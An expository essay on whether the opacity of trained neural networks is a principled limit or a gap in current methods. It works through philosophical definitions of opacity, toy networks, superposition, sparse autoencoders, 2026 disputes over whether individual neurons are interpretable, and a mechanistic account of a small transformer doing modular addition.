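# The opacity of learned machine representations: principled limit or technical gap?

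## In what sense is a learned system opaque?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or the name of an animal. Engineers choose the function's general form, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The engineers can print out all of these numbers, but they generally cannot tell from them what the system has learned from the examples, or why it gives one output rather than another. This is usually called opacity, and a system with this property is usually called a "black box".

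Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether opacity is a permanent limit or a gap in present methods. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement arises because different writers use "opacity" to mean a company's refusal to publish, a reader's lack of mathematics, the length of a computation, or concepts that no person has. These meanings are easier to distinguish in a network small enough to work through by hand.

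### A network small enough to read

A network is built from units, or neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one more number, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum z. The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common, is max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

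Training is the procedure that sets the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the case in which every example comes with its right answer, such as a picture of an animal with the animal's name. The network starts from initial weights, usually random ones. A loss function measures how far an output is from the right answer; with the squared loss, an output of 0.8 where the answer should be 1 has a loss of 0.04. An algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. The trainers then test the network on examples they held back. "Learning" in this field means this repeated adjustment, during which nobody decides what a given hidden unit should respond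 to.

A classic small task needs a hidden layer. There are two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind, which only checks whether a weighted sum passes a threshold, cannot do this. Such a unit in effect draws a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Two hidden units are enough, with the weights that Jurafsky and Martin take over from an earlier textbook:

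```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

There are only four possible inputs, so it is easy to check them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is right every time, and a reader can see why. The activation h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 if both are on and 0 if not. The network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two when both are.

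The pair of numbers (h1, h2) is the network's representation of its input. It is a learned representation if the weights come from training rather than from a textbook author. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same pair, (1, 0). This removes a difference that does not matter for the task, and a single straight line can now separate cases that no single line could separate in the original plane.

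Understanding this network required reading nine numbers (four weights and two biases for the hidden units, two weights and a bias of zero for the output) and checking four inputs. Neither step is practical for large networks. Reading a billion weights, a modest size for a network today, would take about 32 years at one weight per second without a break. Checking every input becomes impractical even sooner, because a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30.

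Even a reader who had the 32 years and could remember every weight would still not know what the network does, because hardly any weight means anything apart from the others. In the small network, the −2 makes sense only to someone who has already noticed that h2 detects when both inputs are on. In a large network, a single unit may have no such simple interpretation because, according to the superposition hypothesis, features overlap and share units.

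*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would, he said, produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. Physicists at least knew about temperature beforehand, whereas someone who examines a trained network has no ready list of things to look for.

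### Opaque to whom

Most philosophical work on opaque AI starts from two definitions in Humphreys's article on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if and only if, at t, there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

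Both definitions make opacity relative to a knower, X, so the same process can be opaque to one knower and clear to another. The two-input network, for example, is opaque to a child who has not learned to multiply. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Hajo Greif describes two ways the knower matters. Individuals differ in what they already know and in what they want from a model. Whole populations, such as human beings, also share limits on the amount, kind and complexity of information they can process. Greif notes that Humphreys allowed for the possibility of science that AI systems can follow but people cannot. Even essential opacity therefore depends on the knower as well as the network.

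Greif takes opacity to be essential to the extent that a knower has no realistic means of overcoming the constraints in force. This reading is sensible, but the means that are realistic change over time. A microscope lets people see things too small for the naked eye, without changing human nature. If a piece of software correctly summarised a billion weights in twenty pages, it is not obvious whether its reader would know the relevant elements or merely trust the software, and Humphreys's wording allows either answer.

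His own reasons for calling simulations essentially opaque are practical. The computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can still read the code and the logs afterwards. Length is still an obstacle, since checking a long program step by step could take more than a lifetime. Even a reader with enough time to check every step might not see how the steps together produce the result. Creel adds that tracing one input through to its output does not help much either, because a model may have a few easy paths and be prohibitively complex everywhere else.

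Humphreys also makes a concession that counts against the strongest reading of "essential". Two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, had asked what would follow if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now work through only by computer. Humphreys replied that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. A theorem could therefore remove at least some of the opacity he had in mind without any change in people's nature.

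Because the definitions use the word "every", a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. A network therefore counts as opaque both to a person who understands nearly all of it and to a person who understands none of it.

Iñaki San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* renames the plain notion of opacity as "weak" opacity and argues that opacity comes in degrees. Anyone who wants to speak of progress will need this idea of degrees.

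Humphreys's definition also depends on what counts as "relevant". He gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician counts as part of the justification and another skips as trivial, and he lets the standard vary with the kind of process. For some purposes, the inside of a network may hardly be relevant. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method where other methods check its results independently, much as people trusted microscopes before they had a full account of how they work. But a model's good record over thousands of other applicants does not show whether it turned down a particular person's loan application for a bad reason.

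### Where opacity comes from, and what is missing

In a 2016 classification that Doboszewski and Elder summarise, Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of secrecy. Its owner keeps it proprietary, but its documentation suggests that it is not too complex for people to follow. Publishing it would therefore remove the opacity, whether or not trade-secret law allows it. Technical illiteracy can also be remedied, by teaching people to read the code or hiring someone who can.

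Unlike the other two sources of opacity, scale remains an obstacle even for an expert with full access. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Scale is the only one of the three sources that is a serious candidate for a limit in principle.

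*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) goes further and holds that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque both in practice and in principle. Opacity in practice is hard to deny, because there are too many weights, connections and training examples for anyone to go through, and a retrained version may replace the model before a review is complete. The paper's grounds for opacity in principle include layers whose meaning people cannot fully identify and systems that can rewrite their own programs while running, but also mathematics that nobody knows yet. Unknown mathematics is a gap in knowledge, however long it lasts, and calling it opacity in principle assumes a conclusion that needs an argument.

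Creel sorts the matter by what a person would know if a system were transparent. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the machine and the data. A person can have any of these without the others, and the examples come from ordinary science:

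- Climate models pick up "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them, until the tidy algorithm on paper may no longer be the one that the program follows.
- Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not noticed.
- Cosmic rays flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and an error of that sort is very hard to find from the algorithm or the code alone.

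In the two-input network, a reader knows the algorithm ("exactly one") and can see how the nine numbers carry it out. Creel observes that someone with the weights and input of a large network could still trace the response of each of its thousands of neurons, and so in one sense knows how the program works. But they lack an explanation of why this network classifies the image correctly and how much each neuron contributes, which Creel counts as a lack of functional transparency. Many disputes about opacity confuse two algorithms, the one that guides training and the one that training produces. People who insist that engineers know exactly how these systems work usually mean the first, while people who insist that nobody knows mean the second, so both can be right.

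None of this establishes whether the missing account can be obtained. Greif divides the literature into two camps on that question. One camp regards opacity as a technical problem that computational methods can in principle solve. Explainable AI, the field that builds tools for making the operations of AI systems easier to discern, is based on this premise. The other camp regards opacity as essential and not solvable by such methods, for reasons that apply either to all computation or only to particular types of AI.

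In Greif's analysis, the camps disagree about what causes the opacity. If the cause is complexity, then whatever reduces or models the complexity also reduces the opacity. If it is the universality of computers, the problem begins with their basic operations. The same few operations can model anything computable, so they bear no resemblance to the thing modelled. A letter of the alphabet likewise depicts nothing, and readers find meaning only in words and sentences, whereas a single brush stroke in a painting may already depict something.

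I think the comparison is less discouraging than it looks.

Individual letters have no meaning, but people can read books because they know the words. Similarly, if networks contain recurring patterns of activation that stand for something, the meaninglessness of individual weights is not a great obstacle to understanding them. Greif accepts that outside resources for interpreting a model's output can sometimes supply the missing relation, but holds that deep neural networks give an observer little basis for interpretation.

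### Four claims and a rival

Someone who calls opacity a principled limit may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

The most ambitious argument is that mathematical theorems make understanding impossible. Creel mentions in a note that the output of some computations can be learned only by running them, and that the halting problem makes some predictions impossible. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A limit of this sort would apply to every knower, including machines, which makes it stronger than Humphreys's essential opacity. But proving that no method works for every program does not show that nobody can understand a particular program. The two-input network is a program, and a table with four rows was enough to understand it.

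A different claim is that learning itself produces opacity. Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex system like those in nature, in which small differences at the start may grow into large ones later, and conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They are describing the course of training, which they distinguish from the opacity of the finished network's predictions. If a training run had reached the small network's nine numbers by an untraceable route, the table would be just as easy to read. The claim therefore applies to the finished network only with the added premise that training tends to end in numbers that people cannot read.

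Another claim is that people cannot understand the concepts a learned system uses. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later described deep networks as having "representational opacity", and concludes that no one can tell how such a model represents its subject. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives the example that people tell animals apart by eyes or fur, while networks often use pixel patterns that people cannot perceive. This claim fits Humphreys's definition best of the four, since it depends on the nature of the knower. The example supports it only weakly, however, because people can understand things they cannot perceive, such as ultraviolet light.

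The last claim is that no single correct explanation exists. The nearest support in Greif is the point that a model's computational elements do not determine its higher-level properties, and that different sets of elements can perform the same function. Even the small network has two readings. On the one given above, it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two when both are on. But h1 − 2·h2 equals (h1 − h2) − h2, and h1 − h2 equals 1 whenever at least one input is on, so the network also computes "at least one, minus both". Both readings give the right output in all four cases and match the network's arithmetic. One might prefer the counting reading because a unit holds the count and no unit holds "at least one", but that preference rests on a view about what makes an explanation good, which the weights do not settle. This claim, too, is compatible with people understanding the network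 perfectly well, since they can understand it under both readings.

The rival view to all four is that researchers lack only tools and effort. It has strong initial support, because they have every number in the network and can rerun it as often as they like with any number changed. *Brokerage in the Black Box* rejects this view outright and calls opacity "structural and enduring", arguing that growth in parameters, data and optimisation makes the path from input to output ever more non-linear and spread out. This is a reason to expect that explaining networks will get harder, but not yet a reason to think it impossible.

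The rival claim also has a weakness, because its holders can respond to any failure by asking for better tools and more time. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify a network, a knower, and a question about the network that the knower should be able to answer.

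## Are concepts tangled together inside a network?

Researchers trying to interpret trained networks did much of their early work on InceptionV1, a 2014 program that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. They examined its hidden units one at a time to find what in a picture made each one active. In the earlier layers, the answer was often simple, such as a curve at a certain angle. Deeper in the network, they found stranger units, such as 4e:55, which responded strongly to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

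Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic units seemed to rule out interpreting a network one unit at a time. A researcher who sees that 4e:55 is active does not know whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and cannot tell what a large weight on 4e:55 contributes to a unit in the next layer. The ambiguity also multiplies across units. Ten units with two meanings each have 2^10, or 1,024, combined readings, and InceptionV1 has thousands of units.

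### Five features in two dimensions

The most influential explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, used a very small network to show how this could work:

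```
h = W x
output = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

Here x lists the strength of each feature, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength). The network compresses x into a shorter list h, then must restore x from h. W is a table of weights with one column per feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a bias, and ReLU is the function max(0, z).

Each column of W is an arrow in the space of hidden numbers. The network stores a feature by adding its arrow to h, and reads it back by measuring how far h points along that arrow. Suppose there are five features and only two hidden numbers. Two arrows at right angles do not disturb each other, so the network could store two features perfectly and drop the other three. Or it could keep all five, with arrows of length 1 spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. This is what happens in the pentagon when only feature 1 is present:

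| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Reading with no bias | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |

The readings are the cosines of the angles. Features 2 and 5 are absent, but without a bias each would have a reading of cos 72°, or 0.31. ReLU already turns the negative readings into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes these two false positives. The bias also lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. Arrows about 20% longer, with a bias of −0.45, would restore it to 1, but any feature present at less than 0.31 of full strength would still be read as zero.

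The pentagon fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. Their arrows add to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2, so the output shows feature 2 at 0.31 and nothing else. The arrangement therefore helps only if features are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is present in about 4.8% of inputs and two or more in about 0.1%. The average squared error is roughly 0.006 per input, compared with 0.03 for a network that stores two features and drops three. If each feature were present half the time, over 80% of inputs would contain two or more, and the network would reproduce many of them incorrectly.

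This would explain polysemantic units. The first hidden number in the pentagon is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4, so when examined alone it responds to all five features. Real networks have many more than two dimensions. The number of arrows that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of units could in principle hold far more features than units, with little interference.

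The toy model used features that were chosen by hand and made rare. It shows that superposition can arise under those conditions, but leaves open whether superposition explains unit 4e:55. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a polysemantic unit with a different cause. In their example, a single unit that is either on or off helps predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own right answer. If the unit is on only in A, the network can give the right word full probability in A but must split its probability evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the unit is on in both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the average loss is about 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit that mixes A and B, although no features overlap as they do in the pentagon.

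### Undoing the overlap

If features do lie along overlapping arrows, a researcher who found the arrows could ignore the individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find them. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 units in a small language model, in these steps:

1. They ran the language model on a large body of text and recorded the layer's activations 8 billion times.
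2. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns each recorded list of 512 numbers into a longer list, by multiplying by weights, adding a bias and applying ReLU. The longer list had 4,096 entries in the version they studied most closely, and up to 131,072 in others.
3. The second half, the decoder, has one arrow for every entry. It multiplies each arrow by its entry and adds up the results, in an attempt to rebuild the original 512 numbers.
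4. Training reduces two quantities together: the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries. The penalty pushes most entries to zero.
5. The researchers then looked at the texts on which a given entry was active, and gave it a label if those texts had something in common.

In the pentagon example, suppose the two hidden numbers lie exactly on arrow 3. An autoencoder that had found the right five arrows could rebuild them exactly from arrow 3 alone, with an entry of 1, or from arrows 2 and 4, with an entry of 1.62 each. The entries sum to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature, which is the right answer. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the penalty favours a wrong answer, because feature 2 alone, with an entry of 0.62, rebuilds the numbers just as well with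 a smaller sum.

Bricken and colleagues chose this fairly weak method partly because they worried that a more powerful one might recover features that the language model itself could not use. They also took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description. The second possibility remains a concern, because researchers have obtained readable features even from networks with random weights.

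Both the toy model and the autoencoder assume that features are directions, that a stronger feature is a longer arrow, and that two features together are the sum of two arrows. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on ordinary language models by adding arrows to their activations. He found a single arrow that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths, and a pair of arrows that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. The pentagon could produce the result about sums, since arrows 1 and 3 add up to a shorter version of arrow 2, but not the result about lengths, because a longer arrow 1 always means mainly more of feature 1. Hewitt searched for arrows with these effects, so the features that a model learns in training may still behave more simply, though researchers can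 no longer assume that they do.

### A shape that cats and cars share

The case for autoencoders depends on the belief that a network's own units are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief as a co-author of the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which presented some of the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, rejects the belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and can study units directly.

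Nick Cammarata now interprets unit 4e:55 as a V-shape detector. In a Chinese-language article for the technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, 高 (2026) reports that the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat also activate the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flame and the spray are the better evidence for this interpretation, because a label invented to cover cats and cars wouldn't be expected to fit them.

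The old reading came from a weak method of finding out what a unit detects, in which researchers had a program synthesise an image that activated the unit as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included many cats and dogs, these images tended to contain whiskers and fur, whatever the unit detected. Cammarata's team synthesised images that activated the unit in much the same way as real photographs do, and also looked for what suppresses it most.

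*Zoom In* supported superposition with a circuit, a group of connected units, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog units. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car in a spare combination of dog units, from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination. According to 高, his team cut connections one at a time and concluded that the supposed dog units detect whether an object faces the camera squarely, with matching left and right sides. That is useful for recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he saw and that he knows of no other published example.

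He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training photographs the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. The small ones have a single car unit that covers many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate units for particular cars.

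A harsher test, which 高 describes, shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were interpretable, but they detected broader features than before. One unit for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of units leads to superposition, the ten units should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

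This result exposes a gap in the toy model. Its five features have nothing in common, so the network can only drop some or let them overlap. Real features come in families, so a network can also merge similar ones and lose some detail. The squeezed layer seems to have done this. However, the toy model predicts overlap only for rare features, and nearly every photograph contains curves. A layer that handles thousands of rare things, such as place names, would be a harder test.

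Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic units to "recursive generalization", in which a unit comes to respond to more things as training goes on, each branching off from an earlier one. One unit in a language model first detected the sound "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sound. In another of his examples, which 高 retells, a unit starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the network had grouped them at random.

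A patient person can connect almost any two things in four or five steps, so the idea is informative only if it predicts something. It predicts the order in which a unit's responses develop. For example, the unit should start responding to "diy" before "do it yourself", which a researcher can check on copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has watched units grow. A stricter check would test whether people can tell real groupings from scrambled ones.

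### Neurons in language models

The question is more pressing for large language models than for a 2014 image classifier. Most large language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information from one word to another. MLP layers are made of ordinary units much like those in the two-input network, and these units are the "neurons" under debate. In current models, an MLP neuron's activation can be negative or positive, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately.

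In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor, related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is less dramatic than it looks. The 2023 project used an older model, GPT-2, and counted a neuron as explained only if a short description accounted for more than half of the variation in its activations, which is a stricter standard than having "one main job". Counting poles also raises the 90% figure, because a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The figure also depends on how weak an activation one considers. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron whose weaker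 activations include other voyages and steam engines, which may or may not belong to the same job. He warns against treating the number as precise and doesn't think much depends on it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reported more careful measurements on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model belong to separate blocks called experts, and a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few experts.

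Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at every step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute happens when they are strongly active. The paper then traces what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and groups the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron deals with Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have more than one meaning, calling them "genuinely polysemantic".

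AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because the word "Colorado" alone rules out almost all random text, even if the neuron responds to only some mentions of the state. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones the judge had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most strongly. The descriptions capture weak activations much less well.

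All of these sparsity figures come from one model. The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put the question to 23 open models of between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose. The other three families of ordinary, or "dense", models show the same pattern:

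| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person reading one label per second, day and night, would need more than three days to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons that matter for a single token. Scale is therefore still an obstacle even when the neurons are legible. Despite the title, the result provides little evidence about whether concepts are tangled, because a very large machine can have many parts that each do one thing. Finding out whether Cammarata's 90% holds up requires checking the labels, which inneratom-ai plan to do next.

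Two of their other findings are more directly relevant to the November paper. Tigges and colleagues left the one expert that handles every token out of their cuts. With its neurons included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the other experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, some of its neurons will look selective because they receive no other kinds. inneratom-ai have not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

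### Why things share a neuron

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that many neurons respond to inputs that look unrelated, but they disagree about why. Some of the best evidence comes from examining a neuron's effect on the output as well as the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of its activations misses the shared name. But its one effect on the output is to make the word "John" more likely.

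If neurons were in superposition, a neuron that served two unrelated features would push the output towards both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once and found them in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against superposition in MLP neurons, but only if making "John" more likely counts as a single function. Someone who wants a neuron to stand for one person or one idea will still call such a neuron polysemantic, and measurement can't settle that disagreement.

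Older evidence points both ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's workings as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one reason for preferring autoencoders. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions of variation across many neurons explained more than single neurons did, and people found them easier to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this to its design. That explanation would not work for *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), which covers modern language models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Features built from groups of neurons that are active together steered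 these models better than autoencoder features did, and related features reused the same groups, so even a clean list of single neurons could miss such combinations.

The 高 article also reports Cammarata's finding that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the features may be artifacts of the autoencoder. Breadth alone is weak evidence for this, because a very broad feature, such as "this text is French", can still be a real property of a text.

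Concepts may also overlap in one part of a transformer but not in another. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from the bottom of the model to the top. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in this stream but not in the neurons. The stream is far narrower than all the MLP layers combined, so it needs much more compression. If features overlapped in the neurons as well, she argues, there would be too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the overlap. She also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts finds fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, so superposition may be unnecessary there.

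If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's audit and the pentagon are both roughly correct, but they describe different parts of the network. Individual neurons could be legible even though concepts overlap in the channel through which the neurons communicate. This seems most likely on the present evidence, although her argument is mostly about what training ought to favour, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in both places in the same large model.

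### From labels to computations

A crowded residual stream would still make it hard to learn how the neurons work together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features write to the stream and read from it, and because it is narrow, their directions overlap. Two features that never occur together can then have a strong connection in the weights that does nothing useful or even does slight harm. This connection looks like part of the mechanism to a researcher reading the weights. Turner and colleagues wrote in August 2026, before the Cammarata essay, and assume superposition in the neurons as well, but the difficulty would remain even with a perfect set of features.

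Labels for a network's hidden units may not be enough to tell what the network computes. The two-input network in the previous section detects "exactly one" because its output is h1 − 2·h2. If its output were h1 − h2, it would detect "at least one", but its hidden units would still have the same labels, "how many are on" and "both are on".

Much of the early scepticism about Cammarata's essay concerned this distance between labels and understanding. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of leading models is understood.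 These comments date from October, before the companion paper. "Hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that many neurons have short, predictive descriptions, but the complaint about the underlying problems still stands. Cammarata told the magazine that his news was not a full solution and that he did not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

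## How much of a network can researchers explain today?

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network is of a small transformer that adds two numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 at 113, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

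### Adding by rotation

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) lists the steps:

1. Each number a enters as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle. The pair marks a point on a circle. The network treats b in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two pairs into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The first of these, for example, equals cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
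3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The highest score wins.

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks at the right answer. The network needs no extra step for sums above 112, because w is a whole number of 113ths of a turn. For example, 120 and 7 sit at the same point on the circle.

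For 3 + 4, with w equal to 14/113 of a turn (44.6°), the number 3 becomes 133.8° and 4 becomes 178.4°. They add up to 312.2°, which is the angle for 7, so 7 scores 1. But 15 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps of 44.6° further on, which is almost a full turn. A small error anywhere in the network could make it choose 15 instead of 7.

The network avoids this by using several values of w at once. The main network in the paper used five, equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 113ths of a turn. If all five count equally, which is a simplification, the scores for 3 + 4 come out like this:

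| Candidate answer | Score with w = 14/113 of a turn | Total over five values of w |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer totals more than 2.6. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing particular frequencies from the network's activations. Removing the five key frequencies made the answers much worse, while removing the others did no harm.

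For thousands of training steps, the network answered the training pairs correctly but failed on new ones, and then it improved on the new ones quite suddenly. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also measure how strongly it was present at each stage of training. They found that the rotation mechanism had been growing steadily long before the sudden improvement, while memorised answers still hid its effect on the network's answers. Training later removed the memorised part.

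This is a success, but the network was a favourable case. Mathematicians already understood modular addition and used rotations to describe it, so the researchers had some idea of what to look for. Earlier accounts also left one step partly unexplained. They described what the MLP layer computes but not how its units multiply, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

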